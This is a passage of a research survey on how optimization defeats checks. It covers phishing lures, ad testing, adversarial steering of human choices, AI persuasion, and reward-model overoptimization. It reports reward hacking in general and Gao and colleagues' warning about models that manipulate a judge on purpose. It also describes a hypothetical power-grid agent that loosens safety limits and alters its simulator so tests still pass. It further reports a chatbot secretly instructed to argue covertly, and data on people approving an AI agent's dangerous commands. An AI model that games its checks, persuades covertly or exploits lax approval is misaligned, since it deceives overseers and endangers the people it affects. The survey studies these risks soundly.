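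Employees in these trials fell for a substantial share of phishing emails from the start. Even the least effective of the ten hospital messages fooled 1.8% of recipients, which would have been enough to count a CAPTCHA as broken. The employees' check had already failed by that standard, so there is no time to defeat to measure. The trials show how often employees were fooled initially and how much that varied between lures. They don't show how quickly a search would raise the rate, because the employers and researchers did not use the results of each round to write better emails for the next.

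The range allows an estimate for one round of selection. If an attacker sent each of the ten hospital messages to 100 employees, the password reset would get about two clicks and the vacation policy about 31, so a thousand test emails would almost certainly identify one of the most effective messages. If nobody had raised the alarm, sending that message to everyone else would roughly triple the typical click rate. The trials don't show whether a second round would add much less, or much more if the attacker also adapted the message to the hospital.

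A lure may lose some of its effect when attackers reuse it without searching for a better one. The German university had run two password-reset simulations in 2024, which fooled 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff. Czybik and colleagues closely imitated them in their human-written generic email, which fooled 4.1%. Employees may have learned to recognize the trick, although Czybik and colleagues mention holidays and unused accounts as other possible reasons.

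Czybik and colleagues describe a study by Qi and colleagues that comes closest in this literature to a repeated search. One language model wrote phishing emails, another criticized them, and the first revised them until the second no longer flagged them as suspicious. Human raters then judged the finished emails highly deceptive. This suggests that an email revised to get past a model can also fool people, but Qi and colleagues did not test the emails on employees at work.

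## How far ad testing and persuasion research move people

Publishers and advertisers use the results of one round to decide what to send in the next, which the phishing simulations did not do. Their main tool is the A/B test, which shows two or more versions of a headline, ad or web page to randomly chosen groups and compares how often each group clicks. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck comes from the versions.

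A single test can only pick the best of the versions already written, but its results can shape the next ones. At Upworthy, according to *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021), writers proposed the most influential "packages" of headline and image they could think of. Editors watched the clicks on a dashboard and, if the results disappointed them, adjusted the packages and started a new test. Lessons can also carry over from one article to the next. *The Language That Drives Engagement* used thousands of Upworthy's tests to work out which features of a headline's wording raise clicks.

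By the end of 2013, Facebook users were sharing Upworthy's articles more often than those of all mainstream American media combined. Rivals copied the style, and in 2016 Facebook announced that it had changed its news feed to show fewer such headlines. Facebook refreshed the check on its readers' behalf, much as an operator updates a spam filter. Testing has continued on a larger scale elsewhere. Chartbeat's *Does headline testing lose value over time?* mentions websites that run more than 1,000 headline tests a week, though Chartbeat has a commercial interest in the practice. At that rate, Upworthy's 27 months of testing would take less than eight months.

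### Why a winning headline disappoints later

Upworthy's archive covers 150,817 versions, 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks, so the average version got about 3,570 views and 54 clicks. With so few clicks, if a test compared four equally good versions, the luckiest would still get about 62 clicks on average, a third more than the unluckiest, which would get about 47. The raw gaps in the archive therefore overstate how much the headlines differed.

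This is the winner's curse again, and Upworthy's way of ending tests made it worse. Editors had no fixed sample size and stopped when they were satisfied. An editor who checks two equally good headlines at ten evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, will declare a false winner about 19% of the time.

Even a real lead in a test can shrink afterward. Upworthy's staff believed that their audience changed from day to day, because a popular article about a celebrity could fill the site with that celebrity's admirers. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe another reason, which they studied at Microsoft: some people use a new feature because it is new and then lose interest. Other people use a feature more as they get used to it, so a test can also underestimate a lasting effect.

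### An ad writer trained on past clicks

The test of Meta's AdLlama gives a cleaner measurement, because Jiang and colleagues ran it as a separate experiment after the search had finished. For ten weeks in early 2024, they gave each of 34,849 American advertisers one of two language models that suggest variations on an ad's text. Both models had learned to imitate a set of curated ads, but only AdLlama was then trained to score highly on the reward model built from past clicks.

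The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.0296). The data are compatible with a relative increase anywhere from about 0.7% to 13%. A typical Upworthy test was too small to detect a gain of 6.7%. At Upworthy's click rate, each version would have needed roughly 225,000 views for an 80% chance of detecting it.

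AdLlama's 6.7% gain was over a model that already wrote competent ads, on a platform where advertisers had been testing text for years. It therefore shows what one more round of search added after many others, whereas the much larger figure for the hospital's phishing lures compares the best lure with the worst, which drew one-seventeenth as many clicks.

Better writing may not account for all of AdLlama's effect. Advertisers chose which suggestions to run, and Meta's delivery system showed the best-performing versions more often. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which gave the delivery system more versions to select from.

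Still, text optimized against a model of readers also drew more clicks from real readers. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, ran one round and did not feed the clicks on AdLlama's own ads back into the reward model, so it is unclear how much more the search could have gained. If every further round added 6.7%, ten rounds would nearly double the click rate, but the easiest improvements probably come first.

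### Whether audiences learn to ignore ads

While advertisers search, their audience may be learning too. Of the four histories, banner ads best support this, because people have clicked on them less and less since they first appeared. AT&T ran the first one on the website HotWired in October 1994. The founder of the agency behind it remembers a click rate of 44%, according to Digiday's *How the Banner Ad Was Born*, while MediaPost's *Happy 20th Birthday, Banner Ads. Now, Please, Retire* (2014) gives 78%. Neither figure is very reliable, because few people saw the ad and agency staff counted views by hand from server logs.

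ClickZ's *Are Click-Through Rates Really Declining?* puts the average click-through rate at about 5% in 1997. According to ClickZ's *Click-Through As The Wrong Metric*, the measurement company NetRatings recorded a fall from 1.3% to just above 0.5% between May and November 1998. By 2014, the average was 0.08%, according to MediaPost. The investor Andrew Chen calls this decline the "Law of Shitty Clickthroughs" and calculates a 1,500-fold difference in click-through rates between HotWired's banners in 1994 and Facebook's in 2011, but he is comparing a novelty shown to a few enthusiasts with routine ads on a mass-market site.

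A falling click rate doesn't prove that people have learned anything. If a website shows each visitor twice as many ads and people click as often as before, the rate halves. The rate also falls when people who never click on ads come online. Even when a single ad gets fewer clicks each time the same people see it, the decline can happen without learning. Suppose 2% of an audience wants a product, and at each showing half of those who haven't yet clicked do so. The click rate will go from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25% over three showings because fewer interested people are left to click.

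Counting people instead of ads removes some of this dilution. ClickZ's *ComScore Finds Sharp Decline in Users Who Click Display Ads* reports that the share of web users who clicked on any display ad fell from 32% to 16% in two years. Newcomers who never click could explain the whole drop only if the number of web users had doubled. Some people had evidently stopped clicking, but the ads or the websites may also have changed.

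*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google used randomized experiments to separate learning from these other causes. Google showed one group of users a different number or ranking of search ads, usually for about three months, while a control group saw the normal ones. Then it showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what users had experienced earlier.

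To track the learning as it happened, Google also showed the changed ads each day to a new random group of people who otherwise saw the usual ads. This group and the long-term group saw the same ads that day, but only the long-term group was used to them.

People did learn, and in both directions. Those who had seen poor ads clicked less afterwards, which Google calls "ads blindness", and those who had seen good ones clicked more ("ads sightedness"). The change roughly followed

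change after time t = final change × (1 − e^(−kt)),

where k, the speed of learning, was about the same in all ten cases plotted. Learning was fastest at the start and then levelled off. If half of it took a month, for example, seven-eighths would be complete after three months.

These effects were often much smaller than the immediate effects of changing the ads, so such learning probably explains only a small part of the thousandfold fall in banner clicks. But search ads differ from banner ads, and three months is short compared with twenty years. Google also measured groups rather than individuals, so the results don't show whether everyone became slightly warier or a few people stopped clicking altogether.

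In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that whether users became less willing to click on ads (blindness) or more willing (sightedness) depended on how relevant the earlier ads had been and how good the pages behind them were. A user who has seen many bad ads becomes less willing to click on the next one, whoever placed it. An advertiser with a misleading ad therefore gets the clicks, while the resulting distrust affects all advertisers. To address this, Google began in 2011 to consider an ad's long-term effect on users when ranking ads, and it later halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

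Ads may still influence people who no longer click on them. INFORMS's *O.R. Study Faults Reliance on Click-Through Rates to Assess Banner Ads* (2002) reports that the more often consumers saw a company's banner ads, the more likely they were to buy from it, even if they didn't click.

### An adversary trained on a model of human choices

Advertisers usually search for one message that works on many people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan built programs that steer a person through a series of choices. Training these programs directly on people would have taken far too long, so the researchers trained them in three steps, using a model of people.

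1. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and the outcomes.
2. They froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against it. The adversary controlled part of the task and earned a reward whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted.
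3. They ran the trained adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the first network followed each person's choices as they were made, and the adversary used its estimate of that person's state to decide what to do next.

| Task | People used to fit the model | New people tested | With the adversary | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target side, on average | 50% if both sides were equally attractive |
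| Responding to or ignoring a shape | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors | 9.5 errors with random order |
| Trust game, adversary seeking profit | 232 | 209 | Higher earnings for the adversary | Random repayments |
| Trust game, adversary seeking fairness | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings | Random repayments |

In the first task, people chose the left or right square 100 times and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, if that side held a reward. The adversary's goal was to make them prefer one side, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each. It rewarded the target side when the person was likely to choose it, and the other side when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Some people tended to switch back to the target after an unrewarded try on the other side, and the adversary learned to put a reward on the other side just after they had left it.

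The adversary succeeded 76.4% of the time against the model and 70% of the time against people, so about three-quarters of its advantage over an even split transferred. The model has to resemble people for this to work. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, succeeded only 58.1% of the time when Dezfouli and colleagues ran it on their model of human players.

The second task asked people to press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones, which made up 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could only choose the order, and it received no feedback about the person doing the task. It still caused 23% more errors by moving more of the rare shapes towards the end, because people in the training data had made more mistakes on them as the task went on.

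In the trust game, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest some with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. The profit-seeking adversary repaid generously at first to win trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A version trained to equalize the two players' earnings also succeeded, so the method can steer people towards cooperation too.

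These adversaries all came from a single round of modelling and search. Dezfouli and colleagues suggested retraining the model on people's responses to the adversary and repeating the process, and guessed that repeating it would often lead to the desired behaviour. They also warned that an adversary can push the model into situations its training data never covered, where its predictions may be poor.

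In a follow-up, *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed the first two tasks with even smaller networks, whose workings are easier to inspect. They concluded that the adversary changes a person's underlying tendencies instead of winning each choice separately. In the first task, the preference people settled into without rewards switched from one side to the other. About 36% of people resisted, and a person's prior tendencies predicted fairly well how far the adversary would move them (correlation of −0.60). An attacker could use this to pick targets, though George and colleagues propose using it to detect manipulation in the records of real services.

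### AI against expert persuaders

Research on chatbots tests whether conversation can change people's political opinions. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a 2025 study in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that experiments in four countries moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases.

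*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The table shows how much more each group of humans moved opinion than a chat about a neutral topic did.

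| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues used a four-round tournament to search for the most persuasive tenth of 1,154 online workers. Those selected then moved opinion about 50% further than random workers did, though higher pay and three hours of practice may have contributed to the difference.

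Detailed feedback helped less. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, received eight hours of coaching. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

The AI's main advantage was the amount it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human groups and AI versions, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely.

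These opinion shifts are not false acceptances, because changing one's mind about a policy isn't a mistake. Inaccurate claims are closer to the bad items a reader should reject, but readers rejected few of them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up".

AI also increased how much people donated. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

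Most of the change in opinion faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had also disappeared by the time participants received another bonus about four and a half months later.

The AI in these conversations had not been trained on their results. Its instructions came from earlier research, which had found that providing information was the most effective way to change opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues have kept most transcripts private, partly because someone could use conversations labelled with their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive model, much as Meta used labelled ads to train AdLlama.

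### Covert argument in ordinary use

Participants in such persuasion experiments are paid to have the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much difference this makes.

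Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot was to bring up the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the full eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

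| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Margin of error for that change (percentage points) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The chatbot had few chances to argue covertly. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of participants had seen the argument. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, and the share rose to 60%. Most political subjects would give it fewer chances. Abortion, for example, came up in 0.04% of conversations.

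Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Among people who encountered the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested many natural openings for the argument encountered it 2.4 times as often as people with few, but it moved them no further. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

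Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately afterwards. Among people who had an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey, encountering it had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison may not be causal.

A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more often or at greater length, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version, participants found the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues had a reward model score covert and open replies to the same messages, and the covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training a chatbot to please its users might therefore discourage open persuasion.

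The covert argument was weak largely because users decided what to talk about and when to stop. A person paid to rate an AI's answers has much less control, because they are expected to read each answer in full, however long it is. Persuasion fades over several months, but that would not protect the rater, who records a judgement right after reading.

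## Optimizing against a learned model of human approval

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the quality of a language model's output rises and then falls as the model is optimized against a reward model. They used a larger "gold" reward model in place of people to judge quality. Later researchers have reused the formulas Gao's team fitted to the results.

### A model in the human's place

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count roughly measures a model's size. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same request, and the gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used 90,000 of these choices to train proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the other 10,000 for testing.

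They then optimized a language model against each proxy by either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Candidates | Proxy's choice, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels or clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
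| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer is a sponge, but the gold model, whose score counts as true quality, gave the pothole a higher score. Scores for a single question vary erratically as optimization increases, but the average over many questions rises smoothly and then falls.

### How quickly the gain disappears

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gain in gold score:

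best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. Their values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues attributed the b term mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. They chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, and it held when they then tested it with up to 60,000.

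For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, so quality peaks at d = a/(2b). The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice as far and therefore four times the KL divergence. Because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n, reaching that point takes exponentially more samples. The gain vanishes at about 5.2 million candidates if quality peaks at 100, and at about 50 billion if it peaks at 1,000.

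For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so quality peaks when log d = a/b − 1. The gain falls to zero when log d = a/b, where d is e times (about 2.7 times) its value at the peak. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would therefore lose its entire gain by about step 2,700.

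| d, relative to the peak | Steps, relative to the peak | Gain left, reinforcement learning | Candidates, if the peak is at 100 | Gain left, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 85% | 6 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 89% | 9,300 | 75% |
| 2 | 2 | 61% | 5.2 million | 0% |
| 2.7 | 2.7 | 0% | 1.1 trillion | Worse than at the start |

In practice, best-of-n takes too much compute long before its gains would disappear, but a developer can lose the gains from reinforcement learning just by training for too long.

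These figures are extrapolations from fitted curves, not measurements. The test with 60,000 candidates reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats, while 5.2 million candidates correspond to 14.5 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it must be wrong for very short runs.

Even data that fit one formula well may not settle which formula applies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the ones in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning formula fit their results well, but a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fit about equally well. Under the quadratic, the gain would vanish at twice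 the d where it peaks, rather than at 2.7 times that d.

When Rafailov and colleagues let the model move far from its starting point, it performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the training data and then got worse.

### What delays the peak

Larger proxies withstood optimization better. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while b fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The peak occurs at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a small change in b can move it a long way. If a is three times b, for example, cutting b by 10% moves the peak to a d about 40% larger and makes the peak about 26% higher.

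More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues compared two language models. The larger gained less from optimization because it wrote better answers to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found that their 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while their 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to this.

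In a more recent comparison, Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on medical and science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged each answer against a fixed list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions. The table shows the stronger judge's scores.

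| Parameters | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |

The largest model peaked around step 240 on medicine and step 200 on science. GPT-4o mini's scores for the largest model's medical answers kept rising after the peak, reaching 72%. The largest model also lost the smallest share of its peak score, about 10% on medicine and 25% on science, compared with 17–18% and 32–34% for the other two models.

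Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the stronger judge would not explain why its scores fell while the other judge's rose. The stronger judge's errors could still have changed as the answers did, but the answers had become more repetitive and formulaic.

So larger models have not exploited a fixed judge faster in any of these experiments. But all the models tested were tiny compared with the leading models of 2026, and they probably found the judge's weaknesses by trial and error. Gao and colleagues' warning about models that manipulate a judge on purpose therefore still applies.

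### Why accuracy tests can mislead

Developers would like to know before training how much optimization a reward model can withstand. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand it equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Those comparisons involved the same kind of answers as the training data, and later studies with more varied judges give less reason to expect this.

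In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on Reddit users' votes for short stories, then trained smaller judges to reproduce its choices. Some judges reasoned in writing before choosing, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on existing stories at every size. But when they used the judges to train story-writing models, the judges that answered immediately produced the better model in seven of eight matched comparisons.

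In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's Elo rating (a score calculated from head-to-head comparisons) rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A writer trained with a much less accurate, off-the-shelf version of the same judge had a rating of 542 at that step. The reasoning itself may not have caused the drop, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. A limited follow-up with another gold model was inconclusive.

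Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 publicly available reward models on maths problems, where a correct answer can serve as true quality. They let each reward model choose among up to 1,024 answers and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the results. They then defined the degree of overoptimization as

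area between the reward model's curve and the true curve / area under the true curve.

Reward models with a low value on this measure also tended to be better for training a language model. Accuracy on the standard type of test, which pairs a human's correct solution with a model's wrong one, explained at most about 3% of the variation in the measure. Tests that compared several right and wrong answers from many different models explained up to 94%. The human solutions were only about half as long as typical machine-written ones, so a reward model could do well on the standard test just by scoring shorter solutions higher. Similarly, the Hotmail spam filter that did better on ordinary mail was easier to beat with a search for good words.

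### How much optimization a set of judgements can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit on the average gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

- σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers.
- K is the KL budget, the furthest the optimized model may move from the original, in nats.
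- M is the number of pairwise judgements.
- p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. A higher p means that judgements made for one request are more useful for others.

The gain in average quality is limited by the smaller of two bounds. The first depends on how far the optimized model has moved from the original. If quality is normally distributed under the original model with standard deviation σ, raising its average by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²) nats, so a divergence of K nats can raise the average by at most σ√(2K).

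The second part comes from the judgements. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the request. Even someone who knew the exact quality of all those relevant answers could do no better than choose the best one. The best of N normally distributed answers is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The 1 in the formula allows for choosing none of them.

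Aouad and colleagues also proved that developers can get within a constant factor of this limit if they choose the pairs well. Noise in the judgements that follows the Bradley–Terry model changes only the constant.

In practice, the KL budget should grow with log(pM). With a smaller budget, developers leave some of the information in the judgements unused, and with a larger one they risk optimizing for the proxy's errors. The table assumes p is 1%.

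| Judgements | Useful KL budget (nats) | Largest possible gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| 10 million | 12.2 | 4.9 |

Each tenfold increase in judgements adds 2.3 nats to the budget. With best-of-n, that is enough for ten times as many candidates. With reinforcement learning, if KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, going from 100,000 judgements to a million allows training for only about 14% longer.

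To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold score on 128 new requests, with up to 8,192 candidate answers per request. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and √(log M) fit clearly better only for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels, although the fit was a little looser.

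So the returns from extra judgements clearly diminish fast, even if the exact formula is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human judges or by training a language model. The proof also assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', so a judgement about one answer gives no information about similar ones. Real reward models do learn from similar answers, and the formula accounts for this only roughly, through p.

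### The argument that strong optimization ends in catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, argues that a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. A reward model trained on human choices can supply such an objective.

Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold set between two levels. The higher level is the value expected when an agent acts without knowing anything about the world or what its designer wants. A robot with random, untrained controls, for example, will just fall over, leaving things roughly as they are. The lower level is the value expected when a highly capable agent pursues an arbitrary objective. Such an agent may rearrange the world to suit its objective,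 and almost any such rearrangement would be bad for people.

They then prove that an objective can keep a fully capable agent above the threshold only if

I ≥ D/q.

I is the number of bits of information the objective contains about what the designer really wants. D measures how far the threshold lies above the value an arbitrary objective would achieve. It is the KL divergence between two biased coins whose chances of heads are roughly those two values. q is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face.

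A simple case shows why I can be very large. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, and that the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The agent will choose the attainable outcome with the highest score, but the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. The objective therefore has to cover a billion different situations and give a safe outcome the highest score in about half of them. Each situation requires about 4 bits, so the total is about 4 billion bits. A pairwise judgement provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion judgements, compared with 90,000 for Gao and colleagues' proxies.

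Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can still be useful. Under mild conditions, an objective containing very little information can improve on the status quo if a KL penalty keeps the agent close enough to its uninformed starting point. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", guarantees only that such an objective exists, so the one a developer trains may not work.

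The main theorem depends on several strong assumptions:

- The agent knows exactly how its environment works and finds the best possible plan for its objective.
- The objective never changes.
- What people value is unrelated to what is attainable.
- The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.

The last assumption is the least realistic, since somebody who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value. The formula stays the same, except that q becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in the group. They argue that q would still be tiny, because similar outcomes are about equally hard to attain. This is doubtful for broad groups, because an agent may have a very good chance of keeping the lights on even if it has almost no chance of producing one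 exact sequence of events on a power grid. If people's values depend mostly on broad differences, such as whether the lights stay on, a safe objective could require far less information.

The two theorems reach different conclusions mainly because they start from different baselines. Aouad and colleagues assume that an answer nobody has judged is, on average, as good as the original model's answers, so optimizing beyond what the judgements support gains nothing, though it needn't do harm. Marklund and colleagues assume that an arbitrary outcome a powerful agent could bring about is much worse than the status quo. The first assumption suits a chatbot choosing among answers it might have written anyway, while the second suits an agent that can change the world in ways its designers never considered.

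### The case that reward hacking is mild

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless and that developers can usually correct the objective once they notice a problem. In the experiments with learned judges, overoptimization produced worse stories and formulaic medical answers. If developers have a better judge to check quality with, they can stop a run when quality starts to fall or go back to an earlier version of the model.

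Developers can also retrain the reward model on the optimized model's answers. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that each round of retraining reduced overoptimization, though the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

Kwa and colleagues proved that developers can raise quality as far as they like by loosening the KL penalty, even with an imperfect reward model, if the model's errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They also searched for strings of text that one open reward model scored unusually highly. The best string they found was so improbable that using it just 1% of the time would move a language model by about 13 nats of KL divergence, yet raise its average score by less than 0.03. Ordinary selection would gain far more for the same divergence, so such strings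 were not an easy way to raise the score, at least for this reward model.

However, true quality eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must not have held there. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

Correcting an objective also depends on noticing the failure in time. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains the software for a power grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves while the risk of a disastrous blackout grows. The designers could easily forbid both tricks if they knew about them, but they can't list every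 trick in advance, and they might not discover these two until the blackout happens.

The catastrophe theorem cannot be used to estimate how quickly a check fails, because it applies to an agent that has already found the best possible plan and does not establish how capable a real agent must be before the danger begins. The measured curves show how quickly quality declines, but only for small models whose worst failure was a bad answer.

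## How well people judge the work of AI systems

Those curves come from models judging other models. Fewer researchers have measured how often people accept an AI system's mistakes, but the results suggest that people accept many of them even when nobody has searched for a way past their checks.

### Approving commands one at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer. It normally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, until Anthropic changed the default on most subscription plans in August 2026. To test how well people reviewed these requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the study replaced a routine approval prompt with one showing a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was dangerous, so approving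 it did no harm. The testers blocked it 143 times (13.6%), a false acceptance rate of 86.4%, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The false acceptance rate therefore rose from about 83% to 95%, so most of the failure was present before anyone had time to get tired. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, some of the decline comes from that difference between testers. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random.

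The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting their own files might check more carefully. But people are usually more careful when they know someone is evaluating them.

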